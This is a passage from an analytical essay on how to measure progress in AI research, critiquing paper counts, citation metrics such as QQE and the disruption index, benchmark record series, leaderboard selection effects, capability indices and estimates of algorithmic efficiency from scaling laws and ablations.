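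Authors who published in both 2021 and 2025 raised their output by 41%, but newcomers with few papers each pulled the overall average back down. The gains were very uneven. Among the most prolific 5% of first authors before 2021, average output among those who kept publishing rose by about a third, while the median stayed at two papers a year. Language models may have helped a minority publish a great deal more, but the same people were also four years further into their careers, and Li's team did not measure who used AI.

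Language models could also raise the number of authors by helping people finish a paper who otherwise wouldn't have. When growth in papers is split into authors and papers per author, these people would be counted as growth in the community. The jump in submissions at ICLR would be the most direct evidence of a change. If submissions really do triple in one year, newcomers are unlikely to explain it, since the number of computer science authors on arXiv took four years to double.

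### Volume against quality

If extra papers are worse on average, a growing field might discover things no faster than before. Ma and colleagues looked for this in 60,406 papers from seven AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They defined a measure called Quality–Quantity Elasticity, or QQE, which compares the growth of citations with the growth of papers:

QQE = (citations this year ÷ citations last year) ÷ (papers this year ÷ papers last year)

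Papers from NeurIPS received 392,189 citations in 2024, 25.5% more than the 312,565 received the year before. The conference accepted 25.0% more papers in 2024. Dividing the growth in citations (1.255) by the growth in papers (1.250) gives a QQE of 1.004, which means that citations kept pace with the number of papers. A value below 1 means that the number of papers grew faster than citations.

Ma's team then sorted the papers into nine research areas and computed the Spearman rank correlation between the yearly number of papers and the yearly QQE. This correlation depends only on how the years rank on each measure, and it is −1 if one ranking is the exact reverse of the other.

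| Research area | Rank correlation between papers and QQE |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and decision making | −0.948 |
| Machine learning | −0.939 |
| Representation learning and optimization | −0.915 |
| Natural language processing | −0.879 |
| Interpretability, fairness and applications | −0.867 |
| Probabilistic statistics and inference | −0.842 |
| Multimodal learning | −0.818 |
| Computer vision | −0.673 |
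| AI foundations and theory | −0.455 |

All but the last are statistically significant, and Ma's team concludes that returns to scholarly impact diminish as publication volume grows.

Correlations this strong are easy to obtain over ten years. The number of machine learning papers rose every year, from 163 in 2015 to 1,357 in 2024, so ranking the years by number of papers puts them in chronological order. The correlation of −0.939 therefore shows only that QQE fell over time. Nvidia's sales or the average length of a reference list would correlate with QQE about as strongly. The significance test also treats the ten years as independent observations, although each year's citations go largely to the same papers as the previous year's.

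QQE's citation counts are also a problem because the dataset has no papers from before 2014. NeurIPS had existed for 27 years by then, so its total of 758 citations for 2014 is far too low. Each following year adds another set of papers to a small stock, so total citations grow very quickly at first and more slowly later, even if nothing about the papers changes.

If every machine learning paper in the dataset received the same number of citations every year, so that quality was constant by construction, QQE would still fall from 1.80 in 2015 to 0.99 in 2024 with the real paper counts. Its rank correlation with the number of papers would be −0.62. If papers got a fifth as many citations in their first year as in later ones, QQE would start at 5.0 and the correlation would be −0.66. The reported QQE for machine learning falls from 7.84 to 0.93. Much of the decline therefore comes from the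 counting method, and the rest could reflect falling quality or the unusual popularity of deep learning papers from around 2015.

The comparison between research areas also gives little support to the diminishing-returns reading. Computer vision published 55% more papers in 2024 than in 2023 and had a QQE of 1.21, while machine learning published 25% more and had a QQE of 0.93. Ma's team itself reports that citations at ICLR and NeurIPS largely kept pace with the number of papers as the conferences grew enormously.

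A separate concern is that papers have become harder to read. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, analyzed the titles and abstracts of 24,772 NeurIPS papers from 1987 to 2024. They used the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where 100 is very easy and long sentences and words with many syllables lower the score. The average abstract's score fell from about 24 to about 13, a steeper decline than in other fields on arXiv. Over the same period, acronyms in titles became ten times as common, and about 89% of NeurIPS acronyms appeared fewer than ten times.

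The most-cited tenth of NeurIPS papers scored only 2.1 points higher on Flesch reading ease than the least-cited tenth, which is weak evidence that harder-to-read abstracts slow research. When six language models rated the same set of abstracts, those from 2022 scored about as readable as those from 1987, and later ones scored higher. Flesch scores also penalize technical terms such as "reinforcement learning," which researchers in the field read without difficulty. An abstract is also a small part of what a researcher has to understand before using a paper's method.

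### Citation measures of discovery

The simplest citation measure is the average number of citations per paper. It depends on a field's growth rate and citation habits as well as on the quality of its papers, because the number of citations made each year equals the number of new papers times the average number of references in each. Suppose a field grows 33% a year and each paper cites 50 others from the same field. New papers make up about a quarter of the field's total, so the average paper receives about 12.5 citations a year. If growth slows to 10%, the average falls to about 4.5, even if the papers are just as good.

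The average also depends heavily on a few famous papers. In Ma's data, the average ICLR paper has 230 citations and the median paper has 35. Citation counts can show which papers other researchers found worth mentioning, but comparisons between years or fields need to adjust for how many citations were available.

The disruption index tries to measure something closer to discovery, namely whether a paper replaced earlier work or built on it. To compute it, take a paper and find all the later papers, usually within five years, that cite the paper or anything in its reference list. Then sort them into three groups:

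- F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

disruption index = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

The index is 1 if everyone who cites the paper cites none of its references, as might happen after a breakthrough that made older methods obsolete. It is −1 if everyone who cites the paper or its references cites both. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) computed the index for about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The average for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field between 1945 and 2010, and the average for patents in computers and communications fell by about 79% between 1980 and 2010.

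Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attribute the decline to missing data. If a database has no references for a paper that has been cited, B and R are both zero, so the index is F divided by F, which is 1, the highest possible score. Most of these papers did have references that the database had failed to capture. Such gaps are more common among older papers, so the average fell as the records improved. Park, Leahey and Funk have replied that some decline remains after they exclude these papers.

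Longer reference lists also lower the index. Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper, 40 of them also cite something on its reference list, and 500 other papers cite only works on that list. The index is (60 − 40) ÷ 600, or 0.03. With a list five times as long, perhaps 80 of the 100 would also cite something on it, and 2,500 other papers would cite only works on the list. The index would be (20 − 80) ÷ 2,600, or −0.02. The paper would look like a minor extension of earlier work instead of a slightly disruptive one, even though its content and citation count were the same.

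This makes the index a poor guide to AI, where reference lists have grown about that much. Ma's team tracks 14 indicators and Li, Jin and colleagues track 12, but neither set includes the index. Park, Leahey and Funk's figures cover AI only as a small part of broader categories, and they stop two years before AlexNet. A version for AI would have to use complete reference lists and merge the preprint and conference versions of each paper.

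*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examines how citation patterns change as a field grows, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014. For each subject, Chu and Evans compared the list of the 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next and measured the share of citations that went to the top papers. In larger fields, the list changed less, and new papers had a smaller chance of ever reaching it. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

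They suggest that overloaded readers fall back on well-known papers, and that new ideas arrive so fast that none gets enough attention to catch on. If this is right, adding researchers to a large field could slow the replacement of old ideas by new ones. The Jones equation does not allow for this because its λ is positive.

There is less evidence for AI. The data stop in 2014, before most of the field's growth, and I know of no full version of the calculation for later years. The nearest evidence is the Gini coefficient that Ma and colleagues computed for each conference's citations, which would be 0 if every paper had the same number and close to 1 if a single paper had them all. It stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 from 2014 to 2024. At most of the conferences, citations were spread most evenly around 2019–2021, during the expansion, and then became more concentrated again. Chu and Evans's result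 would instead predict a steady rise in concentration, although the Gini coefficient doesn't measure whether the same papers stay at the top.

The list of famous papers could also stay the same while algorithms improve quickly. Researchers who use the transformer usually cite the 2017 paper that introduced it, much as they would name a tool. Hundreds of later improvements to training can make models far cheaper without pushing that paper off the list.

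### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the equation) proposed a reason why ideas might get harder to find. As knowledge accumulates, each new researcher has more to learn before reaching the frontier. They can train for longer, or learn a narrower area and work in larger teams. Jones found all three trends among American inventors.

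AI shows two of the expected signs, longer reference lists and larger teams. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that the average NeurIPS paper listed about 11 references in 1987 and 61 in 2022, and that the number of authors per paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024. On arXiv, the average AI team grew by 87% between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, compared with 55% in physics and 25% in mathematics.

Longer reference lists and larger teams both have other explanations. A NeurIPS author in 1987 had far fewer papers to cite, and had to find them in a library. Conferences now let references run past the page limit, and authors may add citations to please reviewers. The reference count also fell slightly over two years, to 55 in 2024, though knowledge can't have shrunk in that time. Teams may have grown because experiments need more engineering, or because joining a colleague's paper is an easy way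 to lengthen a publication list. Pressure to publish would make teams larger even if the field had become no harder to learn.

A better test of the burden of knowledge would look at how old people are when they first publish and how narrowly they specialize, since seniority affects both collaboration and citation habits. Brendel and Schweitzer did this for mathematics and economics. For AI, the closest data come from Li and colleagues, and they are mixed. About 91% of people who published their first computer science paper between 2010 and 2022 did so with an established coauthor. This would fit with newcomers needing help to reach the frontier, but ordinary supervision of students would look the same. However, the yearly number of arXiv newcomers with no earlier publications grew 21-fold between 2010 and 2024, three times as fast as the number who had already published in computer science,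 so if the burden of knowledge has risen in AI, it has not kept beginners out.

A rising burden of knowledge would be one cause of a positive β. If every paper held one idea of equal size, the fall in each computer science author's share of output, from 0.58 to 0.50 of a paper, would mean that research productivity fell by about 1.2% a year, compared with Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 6.8% a year for computer chips. The gap could mean that ideas are becoming harder to find at a slower rate in computer science, or that authors now put less into each paper. Publication records can't distinguish between the two.

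## Benchmark records, and whether they hold up when re-run

A benchmark measures what researchers' methods can do, which a count of their papers does not. A record series lists the published results on one test in date order, keeping only those that beat every earlier result. One of the best-known series comes from the ImageNet contest, which AlexNet won in 2012. Programs had five guesses to identify the main object in each photograph from 1,000 categories. The error rate is the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

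| Year | Winner's error rate | Gain in percentage points | Share of the previous year's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.19% | | |
| 2011 | 25.77% | 2.42 | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.42% | 9.35 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.74% | 4.68 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.66% | 5.08 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.09 | 46% |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 0.58 | 16% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.74 | 25% |

A series like this is an appealing measure of the speed of progress because everyone took the same test, each result has a date, and authors can't raise a score by splitting one study into two papers. Researchers have used such series to estimate how much extra effort adds, as Tamay Besiroglu did with 93 benchmarks. But the table shows that the speed depends on how gains are measured. In percentage points, progress nearly stopped after 2015. As a share of the remaining errors, the gains of 2014 and 2015 were larger than AlexNet's, and even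 the last winner removed a quarter of the remaining errors. Neither column separates better methods from bigger models, and the winning network had eight layers in 2012 and 152 in 2015.

### Faults in the record

Models tend to reach a benchmark's ceiling within one to three years, according to Epoch AI.

A model that answered every question correctly would often score below 100% on a benchmark, because some of the official answers are wrong. MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked 5,700 of its questions by hand and estimated that 6.49% contained errors. In virology, 57% did. A small difference between two high scores may therefore show only which model reproduces the mistakes more often. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a faster check, which looks for questions with odd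 patterns of right and wrong answers across models and passes them to human experts. On nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions the method ranked as most suspicious were flawed.

Test questions can also leak into training data. Language models learn from text on the web, where many benchmarks appear along with their answers. In *Measuring what matters*, Oxford Internet Institute researchers found that 38% of the benchmarks they reviewed reuse existing benchmarks or exams, which raises the risk. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for leakage by writing about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular arithmetic benchmark. Several families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both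 sets.

Replacing a flawed or saturated test makes new scores incomparable with old ones. SWE-bench asks models to fix real problems in open-source software. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which keeps 500 of the original 2,294 tasks after software developers screened out unclear or unfair ones. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% to 33%, although the model had not changed. Scores also depend on the testing software, even when the questions stay the same. The Decoder reports that one model's score on an established test varied between 74% and 80% with the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts, shifted scores by up to 11%, which is more than the margin by which many published records beat the previous one.

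The most serious fault of benchmark records as a measure of algorithmic progress is that a developer can raise a score by using more compute. Within one family of models, performance typically rises as a power of training compute, and Douglas and Verstyuk cite studies that put the exponent between about 0.05 and 0.15. With an exponent of 0.1, a thousandfold increase in compute roughly doubles performance without any new idea.

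### An index of 8,858 benchmarks

Combining many benchmarks and continually adding new ones avoids the problem of ceilings, much as a stock market index outlives the companies in it. Douglas and Verstyuk built their performance index, the Aggregate State of the Art Index, this way, using results from the website Papers With Code. Only 1,106 of its 8,858 benchmarks have ten or more results. For each day, they calculate:

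growth of the index = average improvement × (records set that day ÷ benchmarks added in the past year)

The average gives more weight to benchmarks with more results. Suppose researchers set ten records in one day, with an average improvement of 2%, and added 1,000 benchmarks over the past year. The index rises by 2% × 10 ÷ 1,000, or 0.02%. Dividing by recent benchmarks instead of all benchmarks keeps abandoned tests from permanently slowing the index's growth. Compounding these daily gains gives the doubling time of two and a half to three years.

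Reporting habits affect this figure. A method that raises scores by 2% on twenty benchmarks moves the index ten times as much as one that does so on two, and researchers can choose how many benchmarks to try. The figure also depends on the metric used. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% counts as a 5.6% improvement, but the same result expressed as a fall in error rate from 10% to 5% counts as a 50% improvement.

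The index also reflects gains from compute. Douglas and Verstyuk note that Nvidia's revenue equaled 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022, which suggests that AI was taking up a growing share of all computing. They hoped others would continue the index indefinitely, but doing so now requires a new data source because Meta closed Papers With Code in July 2025.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

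Epoch AI's index rates models instead of averaging improvements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a single scale based on nearly 40 benchmarks. The method resembles item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who sat different exams. It assigns each model an ability, θ, and each test a difficulty, b, and a slope, a, and chooses the values that best reproduce the published scores:

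expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty is expected to score 50%, a model one unit stronger 73%, and a model two units stronger 88%. Models don't all need to take the same tests. If an old model took tests A and B and a new one took B and C, the shared test links them. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

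Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which only 17 set a new record. Epoch's analysts fitted two connected straight lines to those 17 points, and the fit was best when the slope changed on 8 April 2024. Before that date the record rose by about 8.3 points a year, and afterwards by 15.5 points a year, or 1.85 times as fast.

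Resampling the models tested how much the result depended on a few of them. The middle 90% of estimates put the speedup between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold and its start between March 2023 and August 2024. A single straight line usually fitted worse than two, even after a penalty for the two-line version's extra parameters. Scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain because those models were run on few of the tests.

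In a later analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI separates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from other models. It finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The recent trend is a straight line, so the pace seems to have risen once and then stayed at its new level.

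Other measures mostly agree. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. Progress sped up on the index itself, the length of task that AI agents can complete, and a combination of mathematics benchmarks. On these three measures, reasoning models brought a one-time jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, from a programming test called WeirdML that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training.

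Compute may explain part of the speedup. During the same months, new training methods appeared and models began using much more compute to answer questions. Five of the 13 reasoning models that set records are OpenAI "Pro" versions, which use more compute for each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 and the ordinary GPT-5.5, released on the same day, scored 158.7. At 14 points a year, that gap equals about two and a half months of progress. Extra training compute can have a similar effect. Todd warns in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one recent jump may come from an unusually large increase in training compute that developers can't sustain.

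The index's scale is also open to dispute. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ and argues that modeling assumptions determine the size of a point, just as the step from IQ 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. This objection matters less if the pace changed suddenly, because any smooth rescaling would multiply the slopes just before and just after the change by the same factor, leaving their ratio intact. If the pace rose gradually, a different scale could make the acceleration disappear. Seventeen data points are too few to show which happened, and Epoch AI's analysts found that several gradually accelerating curves also predicted well.

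The index is therefore fairly good evidence that capabilities began improving faster around 2024, at least in mathematics and programming. It is much weaker evidence that more researchers caused the change. Paper counts had already been growing quickly for years, and steady growth in the number of researchers would not by itself produce a sudden acceleration.

### Forecasting the next record

A record series may also have a regular shape. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, first studied speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game in the shortest time. They then applied the same approach to 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks up to November 2021. They measured each gain in log-odds, a scale on which cutting errors from 4% to 2% counts about as much as cutting them from 2% to 1%. The typical gain shrinks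 as a power of its place in the series:

size of the nth improvement ≈ constant × n^(−0.57)

By this formula, the fourth improvement is 45% as large as the first and the tenth is 27% as large. To test it, they held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted it from the earlier ones. The average error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no change. A formula in which gains shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 17.3%, so the evidence that gains diminish is stronger than the evidence for this particular curve.

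The n counts records, not years or papers. Shrinking gains are compatible with steady yearly progress if records come more often.

Erdil and Sevilla also examined a theory in which every attempt is a random draw and the record is the best draw so far. Each new record is harder to beat than the last, so if researchers make attempts at a constant rate, the wait for the next record should grow about 2.7-fold each time. The actual waits stay roughly constant or lengthen slowly, so either the rate of attempts grew very quickly, or researchers learned from each record and made better attempts afterwards.

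Luck alone can produce quite a few records. If researchers test n equally good methods, one after another, on a benchmark with noisy scores, the expected number of records is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n. That is about 2.9 records for 10 methods, 5.2 for 100, and 7.5 for 1,000. Each record after the first could become a paper announcing a new state of the art.

### Old and new methods on equal terms

The direct way to check a record is to run the old and new methods again under the same conditions. Results depend heavily on hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as how strongly the model adjusts to each example. Researchers have an incentive to tune a new method carefully, and many compare it with an older method's published score. Between 2018 and 2021, four teams, each in a different area, reran comparisons without this advantage.

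Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, re-ran designs from just before the transformer took over, using an automatic program to tune the LSTM, a network design from 1997, and two newer designs that had set records. Their main measure was perplexity, roughly the number of words that remain plausible when a model predicts the next one, so lower is better. On a standard collection of newspaper text, a well-known LSTM result from 2014 had a perplexity of 78.4. The tuned LSTM reached 58.3, ahead of the newer designs at 59.7 and 62.2. Some of the progress on this benchmark was real, because the tuned LSTM relied on newer techniques that keep a model from memorizing its training text, but the record-setting papers had credited new network designs.

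*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) compared seven versions of generative adversarial networks, which produce images by training one network to fool another. It tested them on four image collections, trying 100 combinations of settings for each version and repeating the best ones from 50 random starting points. With enough tuning, most versions reached similar scores. None consistently beat an early version from 2014, and using more compute to search for good settings often improved scores more than switching versions.

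Metric learning trains a model to place similar images close together, for instance to find other photographs of the same product. Papers in this area had claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested every method with the same underlying network, the same number of tuning rounds and ten repeated runs, and found that the improvement had been marginal at best. Earlier papers had compared methods built on different networks, and some had tuned their settings on the test data.

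In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt many of the dozens of proposed transformer modifications in a single code base and tested them on tasks such as translation and summarizing. Most brought no meaningful improvement. The comparison may have been unfair to some modifications, because the researchers kept most training settings fixed instead of tuning them for each modification.

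At least one record series has largely held up under scrutiny. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models barely changed, and later models still outperformed earlier ones. Unlike the other four studies, this one tested finished models on new data without retuning them. Its result means that the gains from years of competition on one test were real, but it doesn't show how much of them came from ideas and how much from larger networks.

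### Re-runs and leaderboards in 2025

The same pattern has appeared in work on language models. Papers had claimed that new optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training, train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard choice, AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned ten optimizers equally at four model sizes. They found that the speedup over AdamW was smaller than claimed and shrank as models grew, to about 1.1-fold for models with 8 billion parameters. Even that gain would save a lot of money on a large training run, by cutting the bill by about a tenth.

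Kasimbeg and colleagues (2025) found a larger gain in AlgoPerf, a competition that tests training algorithms on fixed hardware under common tuning rules. The winner among 18 entries, an optimizer called Distributed Shampoo, beat a well-tuned relative of AdamW by roughly 28% in training time. Both studies show that an inventor's own comparison tends to exaggerate the difference, but neither shows that researchers have failed to improve on the old method.

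*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) re-tested recent methods for teaching small models to solve mathematics problems. Scores depended heavily on random seeds, prompt wording and hardware. When tested the same way, most methods based on reinforcement learning gave modest improvements, far below the published claims. One popular benchmark, the 2024 AIME school competition, has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. For a model that solves half the problems, chance alone gives a standard error of about 9 points.

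Selective reporting can inflate a record even when nobody makes a mistake. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could test many versions privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good, the top scorer would on average land about two standard errors above its true level.

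The large developers also received far more of the votes and conversations, which they could use to train for the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got around a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together got less than a third. The Arena's operators replied that any developer may submit more versions, and that a developer who submits fewer isn't treated unfairly. This addresses fairness between companies, but the best of many noisy scores still overstates quality, no matter who is allowed to submit.

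### What failed records mean for paper counts

If most papers that claim a record contain no improvement that holds up in a fair re-run, counting those papers greatly overestimates the number of discoveries. It also overestimates the growth in discoveries if the share that holds up is falling. For example, if the number of record papers rises fortyfold and the share stays at one in ten, lasting improvements also rise fortyfold. If the share falls from one in ten to one in forty, they rise only tenfold.

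There are good reasons to suspect that later records hold up less often. Erdil and Sevilla's formula implies that real gains shrink as a benchmark ages while the random variation between runs doesn't, so chance should account for more of the later records. Larger fields also test more methods on the same benchmark, which makes a lucky record more likely. Measuring the trend would take re-runs of comparable samples of papers from different years. The four older studies don't provide this, because each examined well-known methods in one area at one time.

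Failed records may also reduce progress by less than their number suggests, because gains are very unequal. In Erdil and Sevilla's model, the logarithm of the gain follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1, so the smaller half of all improvements at a given stage contributes only 16% of the total gain and the largest fifth more than half. If re-runs eliminated the smaller half, the number of discoveries would halve, but total progress would fall by only about a sixth. In metric learning, however, the large gains disappeared as well.

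Defenders of a large field can also reply that finding a few real gains may require many failures, because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. Narang and colleagues did find some modifications that helped, including a gated version of one of the transformer's internal layers, which Meta later used in its LLaMA models. A smaller field might have taken longer to propose the gated version.

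The benefit of extra attempts depends on how unequal the ideas are. If their quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 ideas is 2.5 standard deviations above average and the best of 1,000 is 3.2, so ten times as many attempts increase the best idea's lead over the average by less than a third. If a few ideas are enormously better than the rest, the same increase in attempts could triple the best result. Somebody still has to identify the best idea, and for the transformer modifications that took a compute-intensive comparison by a Google team.

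On this view, papers that report benchmark records are attempts, so counting them gives a rough measure of research effort, E, an input in the Jones equation. To measure the output, A, researchers need to hold performance fixed and measure how much less compute a newer method needs to reach it.

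## Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers express a saving in compute as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute an old method would need to match a new one. Suppose an old method of training a language model needs 3,000 units of compute to reach a certain loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word. If a new method reaches the same loss with 1,000 units, its compute-equivalent gain is 3×.

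The gain can change with scale. Suppose both methods need 100 units to reach an easier target, but the old method needs 90,000 units to reach a harder one and the new method needs 10,000. The new method's gain is then 1× at the easy target, 3× at the original one and 9× at the hard one. A university group that trains small models would find no gain from a method that gives a company training large models a ninefold saving, and both results would be correct.

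Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the efficiency gain from a new method as a function of compute, f(C). A model trained with the new method on C/f(C) operations matches one trained with the old method on C operations. If f(C) is the same at every C, the gain is scale-independent; otherwise it is scale-dependent. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives examples of both kinds. Layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, sped up the small networks of 2016 and still helps today. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs, barely helps small models but helps a lot once models are large enough to strain memory.

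The rate of algorithmic progress is the yearly gain in efficiency. At 3× a year, the compute needed for a fixed result halves every 7.6 months. Published estimates for AI range from about 1.5× to 60× a year.

### Matching an old score

The oldest method measures how little compute later models needed to match a past result. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown applied it to AlexNet's score on ImageNet. Gundlach and colleagues recount that the required compute had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or 1.7× a year. A later ImageNet study by Erdil and Besiroglu, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that the required compute halved every nine months, a gain of 2.5× a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.4× and 8×.

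This procedure needs many models with known training compute and similar scores. With only a few, its estimates can be badly wrong. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives an extreme example. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies progress of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year.

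### Fitting a scaling law to many models

A regression uses more of the data. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* summarizes a 2024 study, led by Anson Ho, of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The study used a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and the amount of text it trained on. It assumed that better methods have the same effect as multiplying the parameters or text, and that this multiplier grows by a fixed percentage every year. The regression found the percentage that best fit the published results.

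The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, or a gain of about 2.7× a year, which most people round to 3×. The 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to a yearly gain between 1.8× and 6.3×. Over the whole period, methods became about 22,000 times as efficient, while the compute that developers used rose about ten-million-fold. The study's summary concludes that language models improved faster than other kinds of software, but that better methods mattered less than increases in compute.

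These figures cover pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They exclude post-training, which adjusts the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

The regression also assumes that every laboratory's methods are equally good at a given date. But some laboratories are ahead, and the quality of their methods may influence how large a model they train. The regression would then attribute some of the effect of better methods to model size, or the reverse. Marschak and Andrews described this problem for firms in 1944. Parker Whitfill raised it in 2025, and Ho accepts in his essay for Epoch AI that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the study's estimate.

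### Removing one component at a time

A regression can't show which ideas produced the gain. To find them, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time to see what each contributed. They retuned the learning rate (how far the model adjusts at each training step) for each version and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss.

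| Newer component | Older alternative | Gain on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | The 2017 transformer's encoding | 1.44× |
| Gated internal layer (SwiGLU) | Ungated layer | 1.17× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

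When Gundlach's team compared a modern transformer directly with an LSTM, the network design that transformers replaced, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. If the gains from separate improvements multiplied, as most earlier work assumes, it would have been 21.7 times as efficient. The team also built a "retro" transformer by reverting four components to roughly their 2017 form. The modern version was 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one, compared with the 3.55 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

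They explain the shortfall by noting that a Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because nothing around it fits. Likewise, replacing one part of a modern transformer does extra damage, which the experimenter mistakes for the part's contribution. In both comparisons, multiplying the gains overstated the total about 2.7-fold. Multiplying the improvements reported in separate papers is likely to overstate the total too, even if each paper measured its own improvement correctly.

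### Gains that grow with scale

Even with generous allowances for things they didn't test, Gundlach's team could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, far below the regression's 22,000. To look for the rest, they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each family:

loss above the floor = A × C^(−α)

The floor is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and A is a constant for each design. The exponent α determines how quickly extra compute reduces the loss. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At equal loss, the transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM therefore grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C nearly doubles this advantage.

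At a loss of 3.4 above the floor, the gain was 7.9×. At 2.5 above the floor, which takes an LSTM about a hundred times as much compute to reach, it was 29×. Extending the curves to the compute developers used in 2017 gives 77×, not far from the 60× that the 2024 regression study attributes to the transformer. The retro transformer's exponent, 0.089, was almost the same as the modern one's, so the components added after 2017 help by about the same factor at every size tested.

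The other gain that grows with scale came from correcting a rule, published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times as much compute would make the model about 29 times as large and train it on 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, whose model was called Chinchilla, showed that model size and training text should grow about equally, so each would increase roughly tenfold. Kaplan's rule wastes little compute within the range his team tested, but it wastes more as models grow.

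The long-run trend for notable models puts their training compute in 2023 at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, below what the most capable models used. Extrapolated to that amount, Gundlach's account has three parts:

- 352× from replacing the LSTM with a transformer
- 3.7× from the Chinchilla correction
- 2.6× from everything else, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word

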